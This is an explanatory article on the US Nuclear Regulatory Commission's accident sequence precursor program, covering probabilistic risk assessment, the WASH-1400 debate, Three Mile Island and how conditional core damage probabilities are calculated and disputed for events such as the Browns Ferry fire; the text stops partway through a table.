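# Accident sequence precursor analysis: estimating reactor core-damage risk from minor events

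## Reactor meltdowns, risk assessment and the origin of the precursor program

Accident sequence precursor analysis is a method for estimating the risk of a severe nuclear reactor accident from smaller failures at working plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects commercial reactors, has used it since 1979. NRC analysts take an event that harmed no one, such as a storm that cut a plant's power supply or a pump that failed a test, and calculate how likely it was to lead to core damage. Core damage means overheating that destroys a substantial part of the reactor's fuel. If the risk passes a set threshold, the analysts count the event as a precursor. The method grew out of a dispute in the 1970s over how far to trust risk estimates for a kind of accident that no commercial US reactor had yet had.

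### Cooling a reactor after shutdown

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and water flowing past the fuel carries that heat away. Control rods can stop the splitting within seconds, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep heating the fuel as they decay. The reactor's heat output drops very quickly to a few percent of its operating level and then declines much more slowly. In a large reactor, a few percent is still on the order of a hundred megawatts. Without water to remove this decay heat, the fuel heats up towards its melting point, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put at about 5,000 °F (2,800 °C).

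To keep the core intact, a plant must therefore be able to stop the chain reaction, remove the decay heat, and replace any cooling water that escapes. Plants have more than one system for most of these functions. In a pressurized water reactor, the most common American type, the water around the fuel passes its heat to a separate water circuit in large vessels called steam generators. Feedwater pumps keep the steam generators full, and backup pumps take over if the main ones stop. A separate emergency core cooling system can inject water into the reactor itself. Many of the pumps need electricity, so plants keep diesel generators in case the grid fails.

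An initiating event is a disturbance that these systems must respond to in order to keep the core cooled. One kind is a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a break or a stuck valve lets cooling water escape from the reactor. The water is under such high pressure that some of it flashes into steam as it escapes, and emergency cooling has to replace it fairly soon. Engineers call most other initiating events "transients", such as a loss of grid power that forces the plant to shut down. If every means of removing decay heat then fails, the remaining water eventually boils away and the core melts. Nearly every route to a melted core consists of an initiating event followed by the failure of several safeguards. The main exception is a massive rupture of the reactor vessel, which the study's analysts thought too unlikely to affect the total.

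### Multiplying out an accident

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that estimates the frequency of accidents by such routes, combining the rates of initiating events with the failure probabilities of equipment. Its central tool is the event tree, a diagram that starts from an initiating event and branches at the success or failure of each safety function.

An example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. A plant loses outside power on average once in ten years. Its diesel generators fail to start 1 time in 100. If they fail, a steam-driven pump that needs no outside electricity can still cool the core, but it also fails 1 time in 100.

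| Diesel generators | Steam-driven pump | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (0.99) | Not needed | 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 | Core cooled |
| Fail (0.01) | Works (0.99) | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099 | Core cooled |
| Fail (0.01) | Fails (0.01) | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | Core damage |

The bottom row comes to 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, where a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. A real assessment covers thousands of paths and adds up the frequencies of those that end in core damage. The sum, called the core damage frequency, is the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year.

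Analysts can also use the same tree to assess something that has already gone wrong. If the plant loses outside power, the 0.1 becomes 1, and the chance of core damage is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. If the diesels fail as well, only the pump can prevent core damage, and the chance is 1 in 100. Each result is a conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the calculated chance of core damage given what happened or had failed.

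This multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail for one shared reason, can make the estimate far too low. Suppose that one diesel failure in ten comes from a flood that also disables the steam-driven pump. The chance of losing both safeguards then rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011, and the core damage frequency rises elevenfold, even though the diesels are as reliable as before.

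### The Reactor Safety Study

For the first two decades of commercial nuclear power, nobody calculated such a frequency for a whole plant. A 1957 government study estimated that a bad enough accident could kill 3,400 people. To estimate how likely such an accident was, the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, relied on a poll of experts, whose answers were around one in a million per reactor-year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the commission admitted "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

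In 1972 the commission set out to calculate it. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the work, which took three years, some 60 people and about four million dollars. Most people still cite the report by its number, WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team drew event trees for thousands of potential accident paths at two actual plants, a pressurized water reactor and a boiling water reactor, the two main American designs. Because hardly any data existed on the failure of entire safety systems, the team built fault trees, diagrams that start from a system's failure and work backwards to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it. Failure records did exist for those smaller parts, many of them from outside the nuclear industry.

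The Nuclear Regulatory Commission added up the paths and estimated a core-melt frequency of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 5 × 10⁻⁵. Core melt is the severe form of core damage that older studies counted. For the hundred reactors then expected by about 1980, that meant one chance in 200 of a core melt each year. The 5 × 10⁻⁵ figure is a rounded average of the totals for the pressurized water reactor, about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and the boiling water reactor, about 3 × 10⁻⁵, each found by adding up that reactor's core-melt categories. The team gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of 5 in either direction. Applied to core melt, that would mean a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

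The executive summary, the part most people read, compared these numbers with everyday risks. It estimated that a hundred reactors were about as likely to kill a thousand people as a meteor striking an American city.

### The Lewis committee

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. In July 1977 the agency appointed a review group of seven under the physicist Harold Lewis that included past critics and defenders of the study. In its report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the group judged event trees and fault trees to be sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. It could not tell whether the study's core-melt figure was too high or too low, but it was sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated"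 and that a factor of 5 was too small.

Their reasons included thin data and the extrapolation from two reactors to a hundred without any added uncertainty. They most harshly criticized the handling of common-cause failure. Rasmussen's team had needed the probability that three neighbouring control rods would all fail. That probability is one in a trillion if the rods fail independently, and one in a million if one rod failure in a hundred also causes the other two to fail. The team took the geometric mean of the two and reported one in a billion. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," Lewis and colleagues wrote. The arithmetic mean would have been several hundred times higher.

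On March 22, 1975, a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama caused a common-cause failure, disabling a series of safety systems that were supposed to be independent of one another. Five and a half hours into the fire, the only source of replacement water was a small pump meant for another purpose. The plant's staff repaired the relief valves they needed in time and shut the reactor down safely. In an appendix to WASH-1400, Rasmussen's team estimated that a fire like this one had a 1 in 300 chance of ending in core melt. This was in effect a conditional core damage probability (CCDP), calculated four years before the precursor program existed.

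Lewis and colleagues distrusted that calculation too. The last four relief valves had failed after five and a half hours because the shared tank that supplied their compressed air had run out. Rasmussen's team treated the timing as random and calculated a 63 percent chance that the valves would have failed sooner. By the same logic, the committee remarked, a car that has gone 250 miles on one tank of petrol has a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next. Anyone scoring a near miss has to decide which parts of the event were due to chance before estimating how else it might have ended.

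The precursor program came out of the committee's discussion of completeness, since a risk assessment can include only the accidents that analysts have thought of. Some members had a "nagging uncertainty" that something new would turn up. Others answered that American reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years, long enough for early signs of any major overlooked accident to start appearing, and that nobody had recognised any, except perhaps Browns Ferry. The committee recommended that the NRC apply WASH-1400's kind of analysis to important accident sequences and precursors "as they appear".

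One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with much confidence that core melts were far rarer than operating experience alone could establish. At 95 percent confidence, about 300 reactor-years without a core melt rule out only frequencies above roughly 1 in 100 per reactor-year, which is two hundred times the WASH-1400 figure.

In defense of the study, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* conceded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, but argued that WASH-1400's average was most likely too high, by a factor of 12. The NRC sided with the committee. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress on January 18, 1979 (Hendrie, 1979), the agency withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said that it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable.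 It still supported wider use of PRA where the data were good enough.

### Three Mile Island and the start of the program

Ten weeks later, at about four in the morning on March 28, 1979, the main feedwater pumps stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically and the backup feedwater pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed, and no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes. Pressure in the reactor rose. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open, which turned a transient into a loss-of-coolant accident. A light in the control room showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Emergency pumps began to refill the reactor, but the operators, misled by a gauge that seemed to show too much water, throttled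 them back. Nobody shut a second valve in the same line for more than two hours. By then the water had fallen below the top of the fuel, and about half of the core eventually melted.

The accident involved transients, a small loss of coolant and human error, all of which Rasmussen's team had already named as important contributors to risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. Robert Minogue, the agency's research director, later judged that a PRA could readily have predicted this type of sequence. But Minogue (1983) conceded in *Interim Research Information Letter 136* that such models were bad at handling cases where an operator takes a wrong action, such as turning down the emergency pumps.

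The NRC ordered an "Accident Sequence Precursor Study" on June 7, 1979, and work began on June 15 at the Nuclear Safety Information Center of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. These dates come from the program's first report, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982). Its preface gives the start as "early in 1979", so planning may have begun before the accident. The recommendation that led to the program was certainly made before the accident.

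According to Minogue, the agency kept the objective vague at first so that the analysts could experiment. By 1983 it had settled on three aims, in order of priority: to identify the events most likely to have led to core damage, to find accident sequences that PRAs missed or predicted poorly, and to estimate accident frequencies as a check on the PRAs. The first models were crude. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes one standard set of event trees for all pressurized water reactors and another for all boiling water reactors. Each set covered only four initiating events: loss of main feedwater, loss of outside power, a small loss-of-coolant accident and a break in a steam line.

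The idea is attractive because of some simple arithmetic that Lewis and colleagues had sketched in 1978. If an accident needs three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, all three will coincide about once in a million trials. After 10,000 trials, there is only a 1 percent chance that the accident has happened, but the first failure has occurred about 100 times and the first two together about once. Partial failures are therefore common enough to count even when accidents are not, and each one gives information about how well the remaining safeguards have to work.

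Counting failures is not enough, because the probability of the failures that did not happen still has to be calculated. Minogue warned that estimates become less reliable farther along the event tree, and that the estimate for core damage, at the end, was the least reliable. That estimate was also the program's best-known result. In 1982 Minarick and Kukielka put the frequency of core damage for the 1970s at between 1.7 and 4.5 per thousand reactor-years, at least thirty times the WASH-1400 figure for core melt.

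## From plant event reports to a list of precursors

The 1982 estimate was based on 169 events that Minarick and Kukielka selected from about 19,400 licensee event reports. US plant operators must file these reports with the NRC after certain events or faults. The formal system began in mid-1975, so the study also used similar reports from earlier years. Many of the reports described a single failed component in a safety system that could still have worked. Reports of a whole safety system failing were rare.

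### Screening the reports of 1969 to 1979

Nobody could study 19,400 reports in detail, so the reviewers first read a short abstract of each one and asked six questions:

1. Did a whole safety system fail to work, either in a test or when the plant needed it?
2. Did two or more things fail?
3. Did any safety equipment have to start, apart from an ordinary shutdown that worked?
4. Did the plant lose all outside power, or have a rarer initiating event such as a small loss-of-coolant accident?
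5. Did the plant behave differently from what its designers had assumed?
6. Did anything else suggest to an experienced reviewer that the event could have led towards core damage?

An event passed if the answer to any one of the questions was "yes". Joseph Minarick went through the questions with the NRC's commissioners at a public meeting in July 1982, transcribed in the NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report, "Potential Precursors to Severe Core Damage"* (1982). He called the sixth the "Gotcha" question and guessed that it accounted for 10 to 20 percent of the events that passed. Commissioner John Ahearne was uneasy about this, since the result would depend on how much experience the reviewer had. Minarick answered that the reviewers had spent many years analysing plant operations and that several people had looked at each report.

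The first screen left 529 events, just under 3 percent of the file. The team pulled the full reports and the plants' safety analyses for these events, because the same failure can matter more at one plant than at another. They classed 169 events as precursors because each one disabled a function needed to respond to an initiating event, weakened more than one such function, or was itself an unusual initiating event.

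One precursor appears in ACRS (1983), the minutes of a meeting of the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. On February 2, 1973, after an ice storm, staff at the Maine Yankee plant tested the valves that feed water to two emergency injection pumps. Ice on the valve stems kept one valve from opening and the other from opening fully. The reactor was running normally and the pumps were not needed, but the team counted the event because a small loss-of-coolant accident at that moment would have required them. Whenever a fault was found without an initiating event, the analysts picked the most likely initiating event that the fault would have made worse.

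An event could meet all these criteria and still be trivial. Minogue gives the example of a maintenance error that disables a whole system, but only for a short time. The team therefore calculated the probability of core damage for each precursor and ranked them. They called 52 of them significant because the probability was at least 1 in 1,000, the cut-off the NRC still uses for a "significant precursor". The NRC now also requires every precursor to reach a minimum calculated risk, whereas in 1982 an event only had to fit the description.

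The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety organisation, applied its own criteria to the 52 events and rated 14 "not significant". Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, point out that the institute had a somewhat different purpose, which was to find events where a remedy would reduce risk and improve availability. It also used information not in the reports. Basin's team came from Minarick's own company and so was not disinterested, but it conceded that the screening was subjective and that other criteria would have changed the list, though not by much. The institute reviewed only the top 52 events, so it could not identify any that the study had missed.

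### The completeness check

To estimate how many precursors they had missed, Minarick's team repeated the whole process on a random 10 percent of the file and found four more. Minarick told the commissioners that the team had probably found about 83 percent of the relevant events in the file.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If a tenth of the file held four missed events, the whole file would hold about forty, and the 169 events found would be 81 percent of a total of about 209. Because this estimate rests on only four missed events, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 60 to 95 percent.

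The check was also narrower than the 83 percent might suggest, because it could reveal what the reviewers had overlooked in the file but not what operators had left out of it. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky complained that some reports were so cryptic that it was hard to tell what had happened, and Minarick agreed. An awkward example had emerged by February 1983. The study had given a low probability to an event at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that resembled the Three Mile Island accident. According to ACRS, Minarick explained that the plant's report had said too little about the cutback in emergency injection. By then the team had also come across another precursor, at the La Crosse plant in Wisconsin, where the water had fallen below the top of the core.

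The reporting rules left a larger gap because they did not require operators to report a loss of main feedwater, the event that started the Three Mile Island accident, unless something else also went wrong. Minarick told the commissioners that this was the one classic initiating event missing from the screen. Basin and colleagues warned that the reports could therefore make such events look rarer than they were. Operators also did not report successes, such as a backup pump starting when it should, so the team had to estimate how often each system had been called on before it could calculate a failure rate.

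### The current procedure

Operators filed about 8,200 reports for 1980 and 1981 combined. In recent years they have filed between 100 and 200 a year. One reason the number is now so low is that operators usually do not report the failure of a single "train", one of several parallel sets of equipment that can each do the same job. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes three stages in the current process.

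In the first, staff at Idaho National Laboratory read the reports and pass on any event that fits at least one of these descriptions:

- The reactor shut down unexpectedly and there was a complication, such as two control rods that failed to go in or a backup feedwater train that was out for maintenance.
- The reactor shut down because of a listed initiating event, such as a loss of outside power or a loss-of-coolant accident.
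- At least one train of a listed safety system could not do its job.
- The operator's own risk assessment put the probability of core damage, or the increase in it, at 1 in a million or more.
- An experienced reviewer thinks that the event could have led to core damage.

The third item covers more events than the old screen, which mostly ignored single failures, but this step still eliminates about 85 percent of reports. An NRC analyst then reviews the rest and can reject an event without a full calculation, for instance if the equipment was damaged but would still have worked, or if it was out of service for less time than the plant's operating rules allow. The remaining events get a detailed analysis with a risk model of the plant.

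The minimum score depends on the type of event. A degraded condition is a period in which safety equipment had failed or was weakened but no initiating event occurred. Analysts calculate the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) for a degraded condition by subtracting the normal probability of core damage over the same length of time from the CCDP for that period. A degraded condition is a precursor if its ΔCDP is at least 1 in a million.

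For an initiating event, the measure is the CCDP itself. The threshold is 1 in a million or the plant's own CCDP for losing both feedwater and the condenser with no chance of getting them back, whichever is higher. The condenser turns used steam back into water and normally carries away the heat after a shutdown. The NRC has used this kind of threshold since 1988 to keep routine shutdowns off the list. If a reactor shuts down while some of its safety equipment is already faulty, analysts calculate both measures and use the higher one.

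NRC inspectors rate the failings they find at plants, and each finding gets a colour according to its risk. Since 2006 the precursor program has been able to adopt that colour as its own result, so for many degraded conditions its analysts do not make their own calculation.

| Increase in core damage probability | Inspection colour | Status in the precursor program |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Green | Not a precursor |
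| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | White | Precursor |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Yellow | Precursor |
| 1 in 10,000 or more | Red | Important precursor; also significant at 1 in 1,000 or more |

The analysts cannot rely on the colour in three situations. The first is a reactor shutdown, because inspectors do not normally calculate a CCDP for an initiating event.

Another case is when the operator did nothing wrong, or nothing that explains the fault. Inspectors rate failings by the operator, so a fault caused by bad luck gets no colour. In 2023 a diesel generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The NRC first treated this as a finding, then decided that there had been only a minor violation, which it could not directly blame for the failure. The precursor analysts separately calculated the risk as 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other, so the failure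 counted as two precursors.

The analysts also need their own calculation when faults overlap in time. Suppose a pump for removing decay heat is out of service for three months, and a backup feedwater pump fails halfway through that period and is out for three months too. The plant has neither pump for six weeks. An inspection finding normally covers one deficiency at a time, so it would miss the most dangerous part of the period. The precursor analysts estimate the risk for the six weeks with both pumps out, and separately for the remaining time. They find such overlaps by reading the plant's other reports, going back at most a year.

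### The reports of 2024

Operators filed 165 reports in 2024, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). The first screen removed 141, and analysts looked at the other 24. Eight of those reports produced nine precursors, because one faulty diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania counted once for each of the plant's two reactors.

Not all of the other 16 reports described harmless events. Six came from the South Texas plant, and the analysts scored one below the threshold. The other five mostly concerned the plant's chilled-water system. Because some of the problems had overlapped, the analysts included these five in their study of a later fault there, a relief valve that would not have worked. That fault became one of the nine precursors, with a preliminary score of 3 in a million.

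Another of the nine was a loss of outside power at South Texas Unit 1 on July 24. The reactor shut down automatically, and the diesel generators and backup feedwater pumps started. The CCDP was 4 in a million, high enough for the event to count as a precursor.

Four months earlier, a transformer had failed and caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. The fire brigade took 41 minutes to put it out. The reactor shut down, half of the safety equipment lost outside power, and a diesel generator took over. The feedwater valves then stopped responding automatically and let in too much water. This cooled the reactor, and the falling pressure triggered a signal for emergency injection. The pressure recovered before the pumps added any water. NRC analysts calculated a CCDP of 6 in a million, below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million for initiating events, so they did not count the event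 as a precursor.

Because the threshold is set separately for each plant, the event with the higher calculated risk did not count as a precursor. A list of precursors can therefore leave out events that were riskier than some of those it includes.

The tenth precursor of 2024 was also at Waterford. A diesel generator failed during a 24-hour test on October 7, and the NRC considered it to have been unreliable for 94 days. The operator filed no licensee event report, so the fault is on the list only because inspectors examined it and gave it a preliminary rating worse than Green. The threshold for a degraded condition is 1 in a million, lower than the 18 in a million that the transformer fire had failed to reach.

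### Events that leave no report

Inspectors can fill some of the gaps in the reports, as they did at Waterford, but they may miss some single-train failures. NRC analysts therefore also check inspection reports and talk to the agency's regional risk specialists. They are most likely to underestimate the risk when an unreported failure coincided with a reported one. The program also leaves out security-related reports.

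A fault that nobody has discovered cannot appear in any report. Minarick estimated in 1982 that tests had revealed about 80 percent of the failures in the study. Tests are usually easier on the equipment than an accident would be. At the Commission meeting, the NRC chairman, Nunzio Palladino, asked whether equipment might behave differently in a real emergency, and was told that in a few cases staff tested valves without the pressure difference they would have to close against. A valve that passes the easier test but would jam in an accident appears to be working. The reports also leave out accident sequences if no part of them has happened yet, including those that a rare flood or earthquake would start.

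Human errors are easy to miss if they leave no broken equipment behind. On May 13, 2024, an operator at Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee closed the wrong valve and disabled one train of a system that removes decay heat and injects emergency cooling water. The other train was already out for maintenance, so the plant had neither for four minutes. Losing both trains made the event reportable. Inspectors used a list of screening questions to rate the mistake Green, and the precursor analysts accepted the rating.

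If the second train had been available that day, the same mistake would probably not have required a report. When a crew misreads its instruments but notices before touching a valve, there is even less evidence for analysts to find, although Three Mile Island had shown how much damage a misreading can do.

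## Calculating the chance that an event would have ended in core damage

When an initiating event shuts a reactor down, as the loss of outside power did at South Texas, analysts score it by its CCDP. They start from the plant's ordinary event tree and change some of the probabilities to match what happened:

1. Give the initiating event a probability of 1, because it occurred.
2. Give a failure probability of 1 to any equipment that failed or was out for maintenance.
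3. Leave everything else at its normal failure probability, even if it worked on the day.
4. Multiply the probabilities along each branch that ends in core damage, and add up the branches.

A single failure in step 2 can raise the score greatly. The South Texas event, in which the backup equipment worked, scored 4 in a million. Unit 2 of the Catawba plant in South Carolina also lost outside power, on February 6, 1996, but a breaker failed to close, so for nearly two and a half hours one diesel generator could not supply the safety equipment that depended on it. The NRC lists that event at 2 in 1,000, five hundred times the South Texas score. Some of the gap must come from differences between the plants and from 28 years of changes to the models.

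### Treating successes as luck

Step 3 is the odd part of the method because, unless the core was actually damaged, every path to core damage in the calculation includes the failure of something that worked. The analysts treat each success as something that could have been a failure.

The main argument for assigning a chance of failure to equipment that worked is that otherwise every event short of an accident would score zero, and a plant with one safeguard left would look as safe as a plant with four. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. If a diesel generator has failed once in 100 starts, one more good start only lowers the estimate to 1 in 101. Basin and colleagues suggest reading the score as a measure of the plant's "distance" from core damage at the time.

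The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry body that reviewed the 1982 study, objected to combining actual failures with the chance of failure in systems that had worked. The objection was reasonable, because analysts use the actual condition of equipment that failed but an average over many days for equipment that worked. Suppose a diesel generator fails 1 time in 100 because a fuel valve is stuck shut 1 percent of the time. If the valve was open when a storm came, the generator was certain to start. The 1 in 100 is the share of such storms that would come while the valve was stuck. A CCDP is therefore best understood as the share of similar events, with the same observed failures, that would end in core damage.

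The score also depends on which parts of an event the analysts treat as given and which they treat as chance. Both Oak Ridge and INPO gave the Three Mile Island accident a score of 1.0 because core damage had occurred. Basin and colleagues point out that the analysts could have treated only the early part of the accident as given and assigned probabilities to the later failures, which would have produced a score below 1.0.

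### The Browns Ferry fire

The Browns Ferry fire of 1975 shows how far two scores for the same event can differ. Either high-pressure or low-pressure pumps can supply water to the core of a boiling water reactor. The high-pressure pumps work at the reactor's operating pressure, but the low-pressure pumps work only after the crew opens relief valves to let out steam.

The fire began at about 12:20 pm in the cable room below the control room. According to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), it disabled all of Unit 1's emergency core cooling systems. The NRC's *Precursor Description and Data*, the 1982 study's record of the fire, gives the sequence. An operator shut down the reactor at 12:51, and three minutes later electrical boards supplying the cooling systems lost power. At about 1:00 the main steam valves closed, which cut off the condenser and the steam that drove the feedwater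 pumps. At 1:20 the crew opened relief valves to lower the pressure, and pumps that normally served the feedwater system could then supply the reactor. The water stayed at least 1.22 metres above the fuel while the pressure fell. At about 6:00 pm the relief valves lost their compressed air and closed, and the crew did not regain control of them until 9:50.

The Oak Ridge analysts put the chance of losing high-pressure injection at 1.0, of being unable to lower the pressure at 0.25, and of losing low-pressure injection at 0.1. Once high-pressure injection has failed, the core needs both a lower pressure and a working low-pressure pump, so losing either one is enough to damage it. The published score was 0.39. Multiplying the three probabilities gives only 0.025, because the product counts only cases in which all three failures occur.

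| Path to core damage after high-pressure injection fails | Oak Ridge | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure stays too high | 1.0 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003 |
| Pressure falls, but low-pressure injection fails | 1.0 × 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 | 0.05 × 0.94 × 0.01 = 0.00047 |
| Both work, but long-term cooling fails | 1.0 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0675 | Left out |
| Total | 0.39 | 0.0035 |

The first two rows of the Oak Ridge column add up to 0.325. The rest of the published total comes from long-term cooling, the last step in the Oak Ridge event tree. The 0.1 in that row is the value needed to reach that total.

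INPO's three figures give 0.0035, which fits its published score of less than 0.0036. Simply multiplying them would give 0.00003. Minogue notes that INPO left out failures of long-term cooling and the chance that the reactor would not shut down. Adding long-term cooling failures at 0.1 would raise INPO's score to about 0.008, which is still a fiftieth of the Oak Ridge score.

Most of the disagreement is about high-pressure injection. Replacing Oak Ridge's 1.0 with INPO's 0.05 would alone have made the Oak Ridge score 0.02. Oak Ridge counted the function as lost because the fire had disabled the two main high-pressure systems. But one control-rod-drive pump, a small high-pressure pump designed for another purpose, ran throughout the fire and delivered about 100 gallons a minute. Basin and colleagues cite a calculation that about 218 gallons a minute, starting 40 minutes after shutdown, would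 have kept the core covered without any drop in pressure. Opening one valve in a test line would have raised the pump's output to about 225 gallons a minute. The crew could also have connected the neighbouring reactor's pumps.

Nobody did either of these things, but that does not prove that the crew would have failed to think of them, because the relief valves had given them another way to cool the core. Still, INPO's figure of 0.05 implies a 95 percent chance that a crew with malfunctioning instruments would have found enough high-pressure water in time, which seems rather generous. A score of 1.0 seems too harsh, and there is no record of the fire from which to determine the right figure between the two.

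The event tree also did not represent time. Between 6:00 and 9:50 pm the reactor had neither its main high-pressure systems nor working relief valves, a combination that leads to core damage in the Oak Ridge tree. By then the decay heat had fallen enough for the control-rod-drive pump to keep the core cooled. If the relief valves had failed at 1:20 pm, the same pump at its normal output would not have supplied enough water.

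INPO's score is close to the 1 in 300 that Rasmussen's team had calculated in WASH-1400 for the fire. The two estimates are not independent, because INPO used a fault tree from WASH-1400 to justify its low figure for high-pressure injection.

### Credit for repairs and human actions

To allow for repairs like the one to the relief valves at Browns Ferry, the 1982 study reduced the weight of a failure according to how easily staff could have fixed it:

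| Possible repair | Assumed chance of success | Weight of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quick and easy from the control room | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Possible at the equipment itself | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Not possible in the short term | 0 | 1.0 |

In the invented plant with diesel generators and a steam-driven pump, a loss of outside power with both diesels failed has a CCDP of 1 in 100. The CCDP drops to 1 in 200 if the staff could have repaired the diesels on the spot, and to 1 in 1,000 if they could have done it from the control room.

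Minarick and Kukielka acknowledged that these credits rested on engineering judgement. The three values did not depend on how many other things the crew had to deal with. INPO thought the values gave operators too little credit for improvising. Basin and colleagues agreed that the choice of value was subjective, but saw no need for a finer scale because the uncertainty was so large.

Operators can also make an event worse. Human error contributed to about 38 percent of the study's significant precursors. At Davis-Besse on June 9, 1985, the reactor lost its main feedwater, and an operator error then cut off the backup feedwater to both steam generators. The crew restored the backup supply by hand at the equipment and closed a valve in line with a relief valve that had not shut properly. The NRC estimated a 1 in 100 chance that the event would have ended in core damage.

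Analysts now treat the crew's actions separately. Under the NRC's procedure, they first estimate the risk with no credit for recovering the important failures. They then consider whether the crew could have restored the function by other means or repaired the failed equipment. Comparing the estimates shows how much a low score depends on the crew acting correctly.

The NRC has used a method called SPAR-H, published in 2005, to estimate the chance that a reactor crew fails at an action. The method starts from a 1 in 100 chance that the crew misjudges the situation and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it makes a mistake carrying out a correct plan. Analysts multiply these figures by factors for eight conditions, including the time available, stress, training and the quality of written procedures. High stress doubles both figures, which gives a total chance of failure of about 0.022 if everything else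 is normal. A newer NRC method, IDHEAS-ECA, divides a task into mental steps such as noticing a signal, understanding it and deciding what to do.

Unlike the 1982 credits, these methods adjust to circumstances. But if nobody took an action during the event, analysts still have to judge how stressed the crew would have been or whether it would have had enough time.

### From standard trees to models of each plant

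The standard event trees of 1982, which the analysts worked out by hand, could be badly wrong for an unusual plant. Dairyland Power, which ran the small La Crosse reactor, complained that the analysts had misunderstood its cooling systems. They had assumed, for example, that the condenser used for cooling after a shutdown could not work without certain pumps. Oak Ridge accepted that three event trees contained errors. Correcting them reduced the estimated chance of core damage for one loss of outside power by a factor of 150, from 1.8 in 100 to 1.2 in 10,000, and the event was no longer significant.

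Even reactors of the same general type differ. Browns Ferry needed two of its four low-pressure injection pumps to cool the core, while Cooper in Nebraska needed one of four and Pilgrim in Massachusetts needed three of four. If each pump failed independently 1 time in 100, the chance of having too few working pumps would be about 4 in a million at Browns Ferry, 1 in 100 million at Cooper and 6 in 10,000 at Pilgrim. The 1982 study used one average failure probability for each system, so it could not show such differences.

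The analysts moved away from standard trees in stages. *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents, 1985, a status report* covered 63 precursors and used improved models for separate classes of plant. Today the NRC has a standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) model for each plant. These models combine event trees with fault trees that go down to individual pumps, valves and power supplies.

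The added detail makes it easier to include support systems such as compressed air, electricity and cooling water. Basin and colleagues had warned that the importance of these systems might not be clear from event reports when their effects were indirect. At Browns Ferry, a failed valve in a shared air line contributed to the loss of the relief valves. A fault tree can include the failure of that air line as a single cause that disables every valve depending on it.

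Analysts run the SPAR models in SAPHIRE, a computer program that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. SAPHIRE combines the trees and finds the "cut sets", the smallest combinations of failures that would lead to core damage. Suppose again that one diesel failure in ten at the invented plant comes from a flood that also disables the steam-driven pump. After a loss of outside power, there are then two cut sets. One is the flood alone, with a probability of 0.001. The other is a diesel failure from another cause plus a pump failure, with a probability of 0.009 × 0.01 = 0.00009. The CCDP is their sum, about 0.0011, and the list shows that nearly all of it comes from the flood.

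To score an actual event, an analyst compares it with the model, changes the model where necessary, marks the observed failures and recalculates. This often takes several rounds, because the first results may show that an important part of the model is too crude. A second analyst checks the work. If the event is a precursor, the plant's operator then has 30 days to comment, which should catch mistakes like the ones at La Crosse.

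Most of the models still do not include fires inside the plant, so an analyst scoring another fire like the one at Browns Ferry would probably have to add the damage to the model by hand. More detail also does not suit every event. In 1983 the System Reliability Service of the UK Atomic Energy Authority was one of the few reviewers that did not ask for more plant-specific trees. It argued that general trees, though harder to quantify, are easier to adapt to unexpected events, such as an operator switching off a working safety system.

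### The uncertainty of a single score

Even a precise model needs failure rates, and the failures that matter most are rare. The best example from the 1982 study is the backup feedwater system of a pressurized water reactor, called auxiliary feedwater. Oak Ridge estimated that the whole system failed 1.1 times in 1,000 demands. INPO's figure was 2.15 in 10,000, about a fifth as high, and WASH-1400's was 3.7 in 100,000, about a thirtieth as high. If a plant loses its main feedwater and everything else works, the event's score is roughly proportional to this failure rate.

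The Oak Ridge figure rested on eight events, weighted by the repair credits:

| Plant and year | What disabled or weakened the system | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey Point 4, 1973 | Nobody had installed the fuses for automatic starting | 0.1 |
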